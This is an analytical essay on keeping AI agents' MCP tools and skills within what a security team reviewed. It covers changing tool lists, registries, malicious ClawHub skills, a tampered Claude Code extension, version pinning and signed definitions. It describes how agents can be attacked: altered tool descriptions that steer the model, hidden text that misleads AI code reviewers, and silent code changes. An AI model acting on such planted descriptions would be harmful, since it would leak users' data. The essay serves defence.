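# Governing AI agents whose tools can change after review

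## How an agent's tools come to differ from those that were reviewed

An AI agent is a software system, built around a language model, that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools, which are functions such as reading a file or sending an email. Without tools, a language model produces only text. Granados (2026), in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, describes how the model suggests a list of steps and the user then opens the calendar, finds the document and sends the email by hand. With tools, the software takes those steps itself. That makes it useful, but its mistakes now affect real inboxes and records, which is a good reason to review an agent and its tools before giving it access to an organisation's data.

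A review covers the agent as it is on one day. Many of its tools come from outside publishers (whoever writes or operates a tool and offers it to others), who keep working on them and can add a function, reword a description or rewrite the code. Other agents can also install tools. An agent that passed review in March may therefore be using tools in June that nobody has examined, even though no one in the organisation decided to change it.

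Suppose the accounts department of a mid-sized firm uses an agent with three tools: one reads the calendar, one reads invoices and one sends email. The firm's security team reviewed the agent with those tools and approved it. The agent could look up which bills were due that week and write to the suppliers, but it could not pay anyone, which was a large part of why the team was comfortable with it.

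### One tool call, from listing to result

Agents can reach outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024. Announcing the revision of 28 July 2026, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project counted close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits. (How many running agents that amounts to is another matter.)

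The host is the application that runs the agent, connects it to tool servers and asks the user for consent. A tool server is a program that offers tools to agents and runs them on request. It may run on the user's computer or remotely on a publisher's machines. Inside the host, a connector called the client exchanges messages with the server. The office agent's host connects to two servers. The firm's office-software supplier operates the one that provides the calendar and email tools, and a small publisher offers the one that provides the invoice tool.

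Suppose a user asks the agent to write to every supplier with a disputed invoice. The client sends each server a `tools/list` request, and the server returns its tool definitions. A tool definition gives the agent's model the tool's name, description and input format. In the Model Context Protocol specification, *Tools* (2026) also allows a display title, icons, an output format and "annotations", which are statements about how the tool behaves. The host passes the definitions to the model. The model generates a request to use `read_invoices` with "disputed" as the input, and the client sends it to the server as a `tools/call` message. The server runs its code and returns text or structured data, which the host passes to the model. The model now has the suppliers' names in its context and generates a request to use `send_email`.

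No field in the definition identifies the code that the server will run. The host receives a name, a description and, later, a result, but it cannot observe what the server does in between. Tools in MCP are also "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them automatically based on its context. That context includes the descriptions, so a new sentence in a description can change what the agent does.

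Names are a poor record of which tools a review covered. A tool's name need only be unique within its own server, so two servers can each offer a `search` tool, and the name a server gives itself may not be unique either. If a security team writes only "`send_email`: approved" in a spreadsheet, nobody can tell from the entry which `send_email` the team reviewed.

Agents acquire instructions as well as functions. A skill is a package of written instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent loads to learn a task, such as the firm's procedure for disputing an invoice. People or their agents install tool servers and skills from registries, which are public lists or marketplaces.

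### How the list changes

Under the July 2026 revision, a server's list of tools may change over time. A server that announces changes declares a capability named `listChanged` and should send a notice when its list changes, but only to clients that have opened a stream for notices and asked for this type. The notice is therefore optional for both server and client. It also does not include details of what changed, so the client has to send `tools/list` again and compare the result with the old list, if it kept one.

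Some clients reportedly don't even fetch the changed list. A user in *MCP*, a thread on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, reported that Cursor's command-line agent ignored the notice mid-session, so new tools appeared only after a restart. The user reported the same behaviour in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Neither company confirms this in the thread. Another post there gives some harmless reasons for a list to change. A server may offer only a login tool until the user has logged in, or it may offer tools that suit the type of project that is open. A reviewer who treated every change as an attack would therefore get many false alarms and soon stop reading the alerts.

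The July revision adds a freshness hint, partly because many clients and servers had trouble keeping open the long-lived streams that change notices needed. McCaffrey (2026) proposed the hint in *TTL for List Results*, pointing out that clients could not tell a list that changed once a day from one that changed every second. Each list now arrives with `ttlMs`, the number of milliseconds after receipt during which the client may treat the list as fresh. A value of 300,000 gives five minutes. After that the list is stale, and the client should fetch it again the next time it needs it. A change notice makes the list stale immediately, even if time remains.

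The Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) allows a server to change its tools before the hinted time runs out, and allows a client to keep using a stale list if it fails to fetch a new one. The protocol's *Caching hints*, a guide for programmers who use the Python kit, lets clients ignore the hint, and the kit's default is zero, which means the list is stale immediately. McCaffrey considered whether a malicious server might set a very long period and judged the risk minimal, since clients can ignore the number. That seems right for keeping software working. For a security team, the hint makes little difference either way, because a server's estimate that its list will hold for five minutes doesn't support an approval that is supposed to last a year.

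Another change in the same revision helps reviewers more. Alexander (2026), in *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles*, proposed removing sessions, the running state that a server used to keep for each connection. As a result, according to the Model Context Protocol project's change log, tool lists no longer vary by connection. They are also not allowed to change as a side effect of other requests on the same connection. A reviewer should therefore get the same list that the agent would get at that time.

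The protocol's new rule forbids a server from showing one list of tools to the reviewer and another to the agent, but the two may still see different tools. A list can depend on the credentials sent with the request, so a reviewer with an administrator's login may see different tools from an agent with a clerk's login. Long lists arrive in several parts, which may not be consistent if the tools change between fetches, so anyone who wants a proper snapshot should fetch the whole list from the beginning. Servers built to earlier revisions of the protocol may not follow the rule. A dishonest server can also break it, and nothing in the server's reply would reveal this. The next release, which the Model Context Protocol (2026) roadmap targets for 30 March 2027, may change some of this.

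### Fetching again is not asking again

The overview in the Model Context Protocol's *Specification* of November 2025 states that "Hosts must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", and the draft for July 2026 keeps the sentence. This requirement is less binding than it sounds, because both texts open with a convention, common in internet standards, that gives "must" its binding technical meaning only when it is capitalized, and here it is in lower case. The protocol's maintainers also concede that the protocol itself cannot enforce such principles.

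The capitalised wording in *Tools* is weaker. *Tools* says that there SHOULD always be a human in the loop who can deny a tool call, and that applications SHOULD make clear which tools the model has and present confirmation prompts. Here SHOULD marks a recommendation, which an implementer may set aside for good reason.

None of these passages deals with a tool that changes after the user has agreed to it. If the host prompts the user before every call, the user can refuse the first call after a change. But the prompt for `send_email` will look much the same as before unless the host compares the two definitions and displays the difference, which the specification does not require. If the host instead stores a standing approval, the specification does not define what that approval covers, which could be the tool's name, the server, or the exact wording the user saw. Clients MUST treat annotations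 as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, but the specification does not address whether that trust still holds when the server starts offering something new.

The MCP specification's explicit rules do not require new consent when a tool's definition changes. A change notice prompts the client to fetch the tool list again, but the user need not be told. A host can follow the caching rules exactly, replace the old definition of `send_email` with the new one, and pass it to the model without asking anyone. MCP does allow a host's maker to add a consent requirement.

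The closest thing to a hard rule applies at installation. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*, a client that lets users set up a new local server with one click MUST display the exact command it will run, without truncation, and MUST get explicit approval before running it. The guidance has no matching rule for when the publisher later changes a tool, although it does make an approval lapse after a change in another case. A server that relays logins to an outside service MUST reject a request if the return address has changed without a new registration.

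*ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) calls changes of this kind "rug pulls" and counts them among the protocol's significant vulnerabilities. It proposes giving each definition a version that no one can alter afterwards. *MCPS* (Sharif, 2026), an individual's draft and not an adopted standard, would protect the integrity of definitions by adding a layer around the protocol. The July 2026 definition format has no field for a version or a signature.

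### Four routes of change

The office agent can drift away from its review along four routes, and they leave very different traces.

A third party can add a tool. Suppose the publisher of the invoice server releases `pay_invoice`, which customers could reasonably want. The next time the client fetches the tool list, it includes a fourth definition, and the model can call the new tool unless the host holds new tools back. The three approved tools have not changed, but the security team relied on the agent being unable to pay anybody, and that is no longer true. The change is visible to anyone who compares the old list with the new one.

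A tool's definition can change while its name stays the same. Suppose the tool's supplier adds a line to the description of `send_email` recommending that messages about a payment include the related documents. The agent may then start attaching invoices to emails it used to send without attachments. This could be an improvement, or it could disclose one vendor's prices to another. Detecting the new line requires comparing the full definitions, not just the names.

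A tool's code can change while its definition stays the same, and the tool list won't show it. The invoice publisher rewrites `read_invoices` so that its server keeps a copy of every invoice it handles, but leaves the name, description and input format unchanged. The server has no list change to announce, and a client that fetches the list again will get the same definition. MCP's one partial check is that the client should test results against the output format, if the definition includes one. This will expose a missing field but not a copy kept elsewhere.

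Another agent can install a tool. For example, an IT support agent might find that the office agent keeps failing on invoices in foreign currencies and add a currency-conversion server to the office agent's host. The tool list changes just as it would if a person had added the server, so the comparison that catches `pay_invoice` would catch this too. But an agent made the decision, so the firm may later find it hard to name anyone who chose the tool. The consent rule for one-click setup assumes that a person reads a dialog box, and an agent with permission to edit the host's settings might never open that box.

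These routes can combine. For example, the publisher of the currency server that the support agent installed can later add tools to it.

### Remote server, local package, stored file

How easily a tool can change after review depends on where it runs. If it runs on a remote server, the publisher holds the code and can replace it at any time. Inspecting the firm's own machines won't reveal the change, because nothing on them has changed. The firm can observe the tool's definitions and results, but it must rely on what the publisher says about everything else.

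A local package puts the code on the user's computer, where in principle the firm can read it. But many package systems let a command request the latest version of a program instead of a particular one, and a host that starts a server this way may run new code after any restart. The user may have approved the full command, as the guidance requires, yet the same command can later fetch different code. Naming a specific version in the command prevents this, but leaves old bugs in place until somebody updates it. Local code can also do more harm when it goes wrong, because a local server runs with the same privileges as the client unless someone has restricted it.

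A skill stored as a file stays the same until a person or a program overwrites it. It is the easiest of the three to check, because the firm can read all of it and compare today's file with the one it reviewed. It is also the easiest for an agent to alter, because the agent needs only permission to write to a folder. The file may also tell the agent to consult a web page, which can change even if the file does not. Some skills are not stored by the firm at all. The draft overview for July 2026 lists an extension, Skills over MCP, through which agents discover and load skills from a server. A skill loaded afresh each time can change between uses, like any other remote content.

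### Who can see and change what

Five parties influence the office agent's tools. One company can be several of these parties. For example, a firm may build and run its own agent.

| Party | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, who builds the agent | The agent's own code and the tools it shipped with | The agent's software and its default tools |
| Deployer, the organisation that runs the agent under its own authority | Tool definitions, records of calls, files on its own machines | Which servers the agent connects to and which accounts it can use |
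| User, who works with the agent | Whatever the host displays | Whether a call goes ahead, if the host asks |
| Publisher, who writes or operates the tool server or skill | Its own code and, for a remote server, the calls that arrive | The definition and the code |
| Registry, where people find the tool | The listing and any package the publisher uploads | Whether the tool stays listed |

No party in the table has all the information. The invoice publisher knows what its new code does, but it has no list of the agent's other tools and no copy of the security team's reasoning, so it cannot know that adding a payment function invalidates an earlier approval. The deployer knows that reasoning and can see all the tools, but it cannot see a remote server's code. It has records of calls only if the host keeps them, which the specification recommends but does not require. MCP's consent principles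 put the user in charge, but the user perhaps has the least information, seeing only a tool name, some inputs and a button.

Writers on this problem disagree about who should keep such a tool set under control. Some want marketplaces and other registries to vet tools before listing them and remove any that turn out to be harmful. Others want the host, the software that loads the tools, to refuse any tool that does not match the exact version someone approved, a practice known as pinning. Others would make the deployer, the organisation running the agent, responsible, arguing that it decides what the agent may access and can limit the damage whatever a publisher does. Still others would legally require the agent's provider, the party that the EU AI Act makes answerable for an AI system, to reassess a high-risk agent after a sufficiently serious change.

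## Vetting by marketplaces and registries

Vetting tools in the marketplace or registry where people find them can save firms from duplicating work. If a thousand firms use the same invoice server and each is left to vet it separately, the firms with security teams will all read the same code, while many small firms have no security team and won't review it at all. A registry can review the code once for all of them and again whenever the publisher releases a new version. If the tool turns out to be harmful, the registry can withdraw the listing for everybody in one step.

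A registry can also see more than any customer. An accounts department considering an invoice tool sees only that tool and its tidy documentation, but the registry can examine everything else the publisher has uploaded and detect whether thirty new accounts submitted nearly the same package overnight.

How much of this a registry delivers depends on what it checks, and some check very little.

### The official MCP registry

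The official registry for MCP servers holds only metadata. Each entry gives a server's name, description and location, which may be a package on a public registry such as npm or the address of a remote server. At launch, Model Context Protocol (2025) presented the registry as a single upstream source that other registries could build on. The project does not intend hosts to read it directly.

The registry's strictest check is on names. A publisher who wants to list a server as `com.example/invoices` must prove control of the domain example.com, and a name that begins with `io.github` requires control of the matching GitHub account. This stops a stranger from publishing under the invoice company's name, but it does not verify what the server does.

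Model Context Protocol's registry leaves scanning to the package registries that hold the code and the marketplaces that copy its entries. Its maintainers warn users in the *Moderation policy* to "assume minimal-to-no moderation". They remove malware, spam, illegal content and servers that do not work, but not servers with security vulnerabilities.

When the maintainers remove a server, they set its status to "deleted", but the entry normally stays readable. Other marketplaces then have to update their own listings. Model Context Protocol's *Registry aggregators* recommends that they keep each server's status up to date and suggests fetching new data about once an hour. A marketplace that ignores the recommendation can go on offering the removed server.

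The Model Context Protocol registry requires a new version label for each publication and does not let publishers alter an entry afterwards. A reviewer can therefore trust that a version's entry has not changed since it was published, but the server behind the entry may have.

Relying on package registries to vet tools also leaves gaps. MyBroadband's *Hackers try to hijack developers using Claude Code* (2025) describes a fake copy of Claude Code published on npm in August 2025. The security company Safety spotted it on 27 October, after it had gone through 19 versions. The package contained the real program plus three extra files, and its page linked to Anthropic's real source code, which was possible because npm does not check such links. The package had been downloaded only 435 times when npm removed it, so the harm was probably small. But the official MCP registry leaves scanning to npm,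 among others.

### Docker's catalogue

Docker, a company whose software runs programs in isolated containers, offers a catalogue of more than 300 tool servers and checks them much more closely. It builds and signs the local servers itself, from a recorded version of the source code. Docker (2025) describes an automated process that looks every night for newer source code and proposes an update for each server that has some. Two AI agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, then examine what changed and write a report. Critical findings block the update, high- and medium-severity findings produce a warning, and minor ones pass.

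In December 2025, Docker's staff were still reading these reports themselves, though the company hoped eventually to approve most updates automatically. It had found logic errors with security implications but nothing malicious. The catalogue may have contained nothing malicious, or the reviewers may have missed something. Docker's post doesn't give a detection rate, which would help show which is more likely.

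Text hidden in the code under review could mislead the reviewing agents, so Docker runs them without direct internet access, passwords or permission to change the code. These restrictions limit the damage a misled agent can do, but it could still give a bad tool a good report.

In its *MCP Toolkit FAQs*, Docker describes its security measures as a "best-effort approach" and not yet exhaustive. Servers from other trusted registries get a lighter check, in which Docker builds the code, tests that the server starts and works, and confirms that it can list its tools. A version of `read_invoices` that secretly kept a copy of every invoice could pass this check.

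### ClawHub before and after the audits

ClawHub is the marketplace for skills used with OpenClaw, an AI assistant that people run on their own machines. In early 2026, anyone with a GitHub account at least one week old could publish there.

Koi Security, which sells software for controlling what employees install, audited 2,857 ClawHub skills with the help of an OpenClaw bot and found that 341, or about 12 per cent, were malicious, The Hacker News reported. Of these, 335 belonged to one campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc. These skills' documentation looked professional but told users to install another program first, which on Apple computers was designed to steal passwords and other data.

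The 12 per cent is a share of listings, not the chance that a typical user installed a malicious skill. Without ClawHavoc, six malicious skills remain, about 0.2 per cent of the sample, so the 12 per cent mostly reflects how often one group could publish before anybody stopped it.

That is embarrassing for ClawHub, but it is also evidence for central vetting. The research group OpenSourceMalware found that the campaign's skills all used the same control server. Anyone examining the whole marketplace could see the repeated address, but a user looking at one cryptocurrency skill had nothing to compare it with.

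SlowMist, a company that sells security services to cryptocurrency businesses, later counted 472 malicious skills. The higher number doesn't establish that ClawHub had become more dangerous, because the companies counted at different times, while the marketplace was still accepting uploads, and may have defined a malicious skill differently. Both companies also sell protection against this kind of threat, which is a reason to examine their methods but not to dismiss their totals.

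An example from VirusTotal (2026), a malware-scanning service, shows why the definition matters. One skill consisted of instructions that sent the user elsewhere for a harmful program, but the skill itself contained no malware in the ordinary sense. VirusTotal wrote, "The malware is the workflow." A scanner that looks only for known harmful files will count that skill as clean, even though an analyst who follows the instructions will count it as malicious.

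ClawHub first responded by letting signed-in users report skills. Each user could have up to 20 active reports, and the marketplace automatically hid any skill with more than three unique reports. This could remove a harmful skill quickly, but four people could temporarily hide an honest competitor's skill. ClawHub now warns that it may act against accounts that abuse reporting.

OpenClaw then announced that VirusTotal would scan every published skill. The system computes a fingerprint of each skill, looks it up in VirusTotal's database and, if there is no match, uploads the skill for an analysis of what it does. According to The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026), ClawHub automatically approves skills with a benign result, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It also rescans all active skills daily, which can catch a skill that someone altered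 after it passed, or one that scanners previously could not recognise. But if a skill points to a web page and only the page changes, the scanner still receives the same file.

ClawHub has since added more labels and scanners, including NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which appears on the audit page for ClawHub's *OpenClaw Guide*. Publishing remains open. OpenClaw's *Security Audits* calls the audits strong safety signals but not a guarantee, and advises users to check the permissions a skill needs before installing it.

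The scanners don't always agree. Rotifer, which makes one of them, examined ClawHub's most popular skills and reported that a skill could get a D from its own scanner and an "OK" from OpenClaw's, or an A from its own and "suspicious" elsewhere. Rotifer concludes that users need several scanners. It also reported that ClawHub delisted its top skill after some 311,000 downloads, so popularity did not work as a safety check. The number of victims may be lower than the number of downloads. The Eclipse Foundation, which runs the extension marketplace Open VSX, argued in its *Open VSX security update, October 2025* (2025) that bots had inflated the download count in an incident there.

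The three channels compare as follows.

| | Official MCP registry | Docker's catalogue | ClawHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity of the publisher | Proof of control over a GitHub account or domain | Labels separate known publishers from community ones | GitHub account at least a week old (early 2026 rule) |
| Automated scan | Left to package registries and other marketplaces | Automated tests, plus AI review of local servers' code | VirusTotal and other scanners |
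| Human review | Limited; maintainers can take servers down by hand | Staff review submissions | Moderators review reports and serious findings |
| Review of updates | New version label, but no scan of the code | AI review of source changes to local servers, with staff reading the reports in December 2025 | Scan of published skills and a daily re-scan |
| Removal | Status becomes "deleted"; entry usually stays readable | Docker may remove servers that break its standards | Moderators can hide, quarantine or revoke a release |
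| Reach into installed copies | Depends on other marketplaces and hosts | A user who removes a server still has its image and stored passwords | Restrictions apply to new installations |

The last row is the weakest for all three. Taking a tool off a list protects the people who have not installed it yet.

### A genuine listing with tampered code

On 29 October 2026, a tampered version of the Claude Code extension tested both entry and removal controls at Cursor's own extension marketplace. It appeared under Anthropic's real listing and was available from about 2:27 a.m. until 1:35 p.m. Pacific time, according to CNA's *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension*. Cursor said no more than 5,000 users were affected.

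The extension tried to give an attacker lasting remote access to the user's machine. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) reports that, according to Cursor, this would have failed on most Mac and Windows machines because it needed administrator rights that the extension lacked. The extension still sent out information about the machines, including the names, but not the values, of settings that looked like passwords or access keys.

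The publisher's name would not have warned a careful user. Ax Sharma of the security company Manifold told Help Net Security, "Checking the publisher name doesn't help when the publisher is real." An identity check confirms who owns a listing, and Anthropic did own this one, but someone else had supplied the code.

It is still unclear where the tampering took place. Phorion, the security company that analysed the extension, said it had found the bad version on Open VSX, but Sharma disputed reports that Open VSX carried it. This affects who is to blame, since a copy on Open VSX might mean that Cursor had passed on another marketplace's bad file. Punto Informatico's *Estensione Claude Code di Cursor installa backdoor SSH* noted that Cursor had not explained how the intruder got in. According to Mynavi News' *Claude Codeを装う悪意ある拡張機能がCursorで配布、SSHバックドア設置を試みる* (2026), Anthropic told Microsoft that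 its own systems were not compromised.

Once Cursor knew about the tampering, it acted quickly and on a scale no customer could have matched. It removed the bad version, shut down the whole marketplace, looked for other tampered extensions, replaced its access keys and rebuilt the service. These steps were enough to protect anyone who had not yet installed the extension.

Uninstalling the extension was not enough for people who already had it, because it left separate programs running. Cursor published clean-up scripts and advised users to change every password the machine could reach. The only measure that worked on all the infected machines at once came from outside the marketplace, when the company hosting the attacker's server took it offline. This cut the remote connection and stopped the reports.

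This case complicates the argument from cost. A single check can serve every installer, but if it fails, they are all affected, and a firm that had stopped doing its own checks would have had no second check to rely on.

### Where the app-store comparison breaks down

People who favour central vetting often compare tool marketplaces to phone app stores or to the package registries from which programmers download code. Much of the comparison holds, because all these services face impostors, bad updates and popular products that turn out to be harmful, and a vigilant operator can meaningfully reduce the harm.

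Two marketplaces handled the same malicious extension very differently in 2025. The extension imitated a popular programming aid named "solidity". Microsoft's VS Code team said its marketplace had removed the extension within seconds of publication, according to Snyk's *Cursor IDE malware extension compromise in USD500k crypto heist*. On Open VSX, the fake ranked above the genuine extension in search results and reached 54,000 downloads, according to SC Media's *Fake Visual Studio Code extension for Cursor led to $500K theft*. One developer who installed it lost $500,000 in cryptocurrency. After Open VSX removed it, another appeared with the same harmful function and an almost identical developer name.

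Microsoft's vetting did not catch every malicious extension. In November 2025 its marketplace accepted one whose public description said that it encrypted the user's files. A human reader could have rejected it from that sentence alone. A researcher reported the extension, but according to TechRadar's *Malicious AI-made extension with ransomware capabilities*, it was still available about eight hours after he published his findings.

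In all these cases the marketplace at least had a copy of the code. For a remote tool server, the registry has only an address, and the publisher can change the code without sending the registry anything. The registry can approve version 1.2 of the invoice server on Monday, and on Tuesday the publisher can run different code at the same address under the same version label.

According to Model Context Protocol's *Remote servers*, the official MCP registry does not verify that the publisher of a remote server controls the address in the listing. A publisher who has proved control of example.com may list an address on another domain, and several publishers may list the same address. Because a remote server has no package, the usual check on package ownership doesn't apply, and no package registry scans the code. That leaves scanning to downstream marketplaces, which can't see the code either.

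Reporting has a similar gap for remote servers. Model Context Protocol guidance is to report a malicious server to the package registry that holds it, then to the MCP registry. A remote server may not be in a package registry. Even if the MCP registry deletes the listing, the server's address keeps working, so a firm that has already connected stays connected unless its host checks the listing's status and acts on it.

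App stores can vet phone apps that depend on remote servers because they can still inspect the app itself, and the phone limits what the app can access. With a remote tool, a registry has no app to inspect. The registry can regularly call the server, compare its tool definitions with the approved ones and test its answers. Like a firm's own comparison of tool lists, these checks would miss new code behind an unchanged definition.

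Brandes (2026) argues in *The Custody Envelope Threshold* that an organisation should directly admit outside software only if it knows exactly what the software is, controls how it arrives and can withdraw it. He scores each of these from 0 to 3, along with the authority the software receives, and none of the three should score lower than the authority. An invoice tool with access to internal records and some passwords would probably score 2 for authority. If the firm reached the tool through a web address whose content can change, it would score 0 for identity, so the firm should not connect to it directly. The firm would have to get better proof of what the tool is, give it less access, go through an intermediary or refuse it.

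Brandes concedes that his model fits poorly when an organisation buys a hosted service and never takes in any software, and a remote tool server is close to that case. A registry can supply much of what he asks for when it holds the package, but little more than a name for a remote server.

### What strict gatekeeping costs

The most obvious drawback of a stricter registry is delay. Docker makes a new server available within 24 hours of approval, but a publisher with an urgent security fix may have to wait for that approval while customers run the faulty version. Registries can sort updates by risk, as Docker does, so that minor ones pass quickly. This works if the reviewer sorts them correctly, but an update's size is a poor guide to its risk. In one email tool that Docker cites, a single added line sent copies of outgoing messages to an attacker.

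A strong marketplace also gives its owner power over competitors. Microsoft's terms allow only its own products to use its extension marketplace, so Cursor and other rival editors rely on Open VSX. Cybersecurity Help's *AI-powered VS Code forks expose developers to extension supply chain risks* reports that Koi found a resulting security risk for those editors' users. The editors had inherited Microsoft's list of recommended extensions, but some of those extensions did not exist on Open VSX, so anyone could claim their names there.

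Open standards partly protect honest publishers from unfair gatekeepers. The MCP project publishes a common interface that any registry can adopt, so hosts can switch between registries and a publisher rejected by one can try another. Malicious publishers can do the same, so a tool removed from one registry is seldom removed from all of them.

Small publishers bear much of the burden of strict rules. Stacklok's *Registry criteria*, which covers the ToolHive registry, requires fully open source code and includes measures such as a project's stars, its forks (copies that others have made to work on) and how active its contributors are. The registry could reject the invoice server immediately if the small company behind it keeps the code private. If the company opened the code, the project might still look weak next to a large company's, however careful its two programmers were. Stars are also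 questionable evidence of safety, given what happened to ClawHub's top skill.

Docker's alternative is to admit and label community servers, and to review their code like anyone else's. That seems fairer, and it keeps small publishers in a system where somebody examines their work. But busy people may treat the label for a known publisher as the result of the review, and the dangerous listing on 29 October came from a known publisher.

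A registry could handle all of these trade-offs well and still approve `pay_invoice`, which works as described and which many customers want. Its operators know no more than the publisher does about why a particular firm's security team accepted the agent.

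## Approval tied to an exact version of a tool

Another view gives control to the host. Its supporters argue that a security team's approval covers only the version it examined. If the publisher then changes the tool, they say, the host should refuse the new version until someone at the firm approves it.

A host that pins its tools would hold back `pay_invoice` because the firm's team never approved it. The host only has to check its record of approved tools, so it doesn't need to assess whether the tool is dangerous.

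### Pinning the email tool

Suppose the office-software supplier's server lists `send_email` with the description "Sends an email after the user confirms it." and an input format with three text fields. The firm's security team has read this definition and found it acceptable.

The host first puts the definition into a standard form. The same definition can arrive with its fields in another order or with extra spaces, and these differences would change the fingerprint without changing the tool. Sharif uses RFC 8785, a published standard that sorts the fields by name, removes optional spaces and fixes how to write numbers. The email tool becomes one line of text:

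```
{"description":"Sends an email after the user confirms it.","inputSchema":{"properties":{"body":{"type":"string"},"subject":{"type":"string"},"to":{"type":"string"}},"type":"object"},"name":"send_email"}
```

The host then runs this line through a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns text of any length into a 64-character fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different texts that share one.

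Next, the host stores the fingerprint with the server's identity, the tool's name, the approver's name and the date. It should keep the full definition too, because nobody can recover the text from the fingerprint. mcpseal, a free command-line program for pinning, writes its fingerprints to a lock file that programmers keep with their project's code, so others can inspect an approval's history.

Whenever the host fetches the tool list, it repeats the first two steps and compares the new fingerprints with the stored ones. It has to do this before passing anything to the model, because a tool's description can influence the model even if the model never calls the tool. Under the July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol, tool lists no longer vary by connection, so a mismatch is now more likely to mean that the tool has changed.

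If the fingerprints match, the host passes the definition to the model. If they don't, the host withholds `send_email`, leaves the other tools alone and shows the approver the old and new texts side by side. The model can use the new version only after the approver accepts it and the host stores a new record.

Now suppose the supplier changes "after" to "before", so that the description reads "Sends an email before the user confirms it." The name and input format are the same, and a busy person could easily miss the new word. The fingerprint changes completely. A familiar test sentence shows the size of the effect:

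| Text | Start of its SHA-256 fingerprint |
|---|---|
| The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog | `d7a8fbb307d78094` |
| The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy cog | `e4c4d8f3bf76b692` |

The two strings match in only two of the sixteen positions, which could easily happen with two random strings. Correcting a spelling mistake would change the fingerprint just as much, so the fingerprint shows that something changed but not whether the change matters. *Detecting MCP Rug Pulls When an Approved Tool Rewrites Its Own Description*, from trackr.live, warns that ordinary version updates therefore trigger the same alert as malicious changes.

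The check detects changes only in the parts of the definition included in the fingerprint. mcpseal covers the name, description and input format, but not the annotations or output format. In *hardened-mcp-server*, a personal learning project, jkelly-dev1 found that a fingerprint of only what the approval dialog had displayed caught one of eight changes. That result comes from one programmer's test set and isn't a general detection rate, but it seems right that the fingerprint should cover everything the model or the host will use, including the small descriptions inside the input format that few people read.

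Pinning approval to an exact version works differently for local and remote tools. If a publisher releases a bad version of a local package, the firm can refuse it and keep running the approved one. If the publisher changes a remote tool, the host can refuse to call it, but the old version may no longer exist. An accounts department that used the tool for email, for example, would then have no email tool until somebody reviewed the new version, which puts a lot of pressure on the reviewer to approve it.

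### What a name, a signature and a build record prove

A fingerprint can show that a tool changed, but not who changed it. To find that out, a firm needs provenance, which is evidence of who published the tool, what source it was built from and whether anybody altered it before it reached the firm. Provenance has several layers, and each proves less than people tend to assume.

| Evidence | What it proves | What it leaves open |
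|---|---|---|
| Verified publisher name | The publisher controls a certain account or domain | Who supplied the code listed under that name |
| Signed definition | The holder of a certain key approved this exact definition | What the code behind the definition does |
| Signed package | The holder of a certain key released these exact files | Which source code the files came from |
| Build record | A certain build system made the package from a certain version of the source | Whether the source is safe |
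| Public log of versions | The publisher released this version openly, and later changes to the log would show | Whether anyone has examined the version |

The publisher digitally signs the definition or package with a private key, which it keeps secret. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if even one character of the signed content has changed.

A signature only helps if the host got the public key from a reliable source, since an impostor can enclose a key as easily as a signature. Bhatt and colleagues suggest that host makers could ship publishers' keys with their software, or that a trusted key registry could supply them. The *Tool Signing Specification v1*, a draft from January 2026, lets a host rely on a key enclosed with the definition only if the organisation has explicitly allowed this. A valid signature from a stranger shouldn't count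 for much, and the specification separates the question of who signed a tool from whose signatures the organisation accepts.

The build record matters most to a firm that reads source code. If the security team reads the invoice server's source and finds nothing wrong, it still can't tell without a build record whether the package it installs came from that source. The publisher of the fake Claude Code package on npm exploited this gap.

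A public log also helps the publisher. If somebody steals the invoice company's signing key and releases a version, the company can find a log entry for a release it never made. A customer can also check whether it received the same version as everybody else. Both benefits depend on somebody reading the log.

A publisher who is honest but careless, or dishonest but willing to be identified, could supply all five kinds of evidence for a tool that leaks data. The evidence would still help after a leak, because the firm would know whom to blame and which version to remove.

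### Signed versions and renewed consent

The Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI), which Bhatt and colleagues proposed in 2025, combines pinning with signatures. The publisher signs a definition that includes a version number and the permissions the tool needs, and must issue a new signed version for any change. When a client receives a definition, it goes through these steps:

1. It checks the signature and rejects the tool if the check fails.
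2. If it has no earlier approval for the tool, it asks the user.
3. If the version is newer than the approved one, it asks the user again.
4. If the version is the same but the fingerprint differs, it logs tampering and asks the user whether to re-approve.
5. If the version is older, it logs a warning and leaves the decision to local policy.
6. If it accepts the tool, it stores the version, the fingerprint and the permissions.

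The fourth step seems too lenient. By that point the signature check has passed, so someone with the publisher's key has signed two different texts under one version number. This breaks ETDI's central rule, and a user shown a dialog box has little basis for overriding the violation. The host would do better to refuse the tool and alert the security team.

Under ETDI, a publisher may also include a fingerprint of the "API contract", a formal description of the requests that the tool's underlying service accepts and the replies it gives. If the publisher changes that interface, the fingerprint changes and the user has to approve the tool again, even if the tool's own description stays the same.

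But a contract describes an interface, and the code behind it can change while the contract stays the same. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of a wallpaper tool that a user approves. Its publisher later changes the server's code so that the tool also looks through the user's documents and uploads financial files, but keeps the old version number. ETDI's rules would require a new version for this change. ETDI is still weaker against this example than the paper suggests, because a dishonest publisher could ignore the rule, and the client's check would pass if the definition and contract stayed the same.

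The proposal's second part could limit the damage. Before each call, a policy engine would check which tool is acting, what action it is attempting, on which data, and in what circumstances. The office agent's engine could allow `send_email` to write only to known suppliers. It could also block one tool from calling another, or stop a chain of calls that gets too long. But the engine can only block actions that pass through it, so it couldn't stop the wallpaper tool from reading the disk directly.

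Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that each check takes time, that publishers have to protect their keys, and that users may struggle to understand the policies they are supposed to approve. Their code shows that the design can be built, but they don't measure how many harmful changes it catches or how often it interrupts people. The frequency of interruptions matters a great deal because a user who gets twenty requests a day will probably stop reading them.

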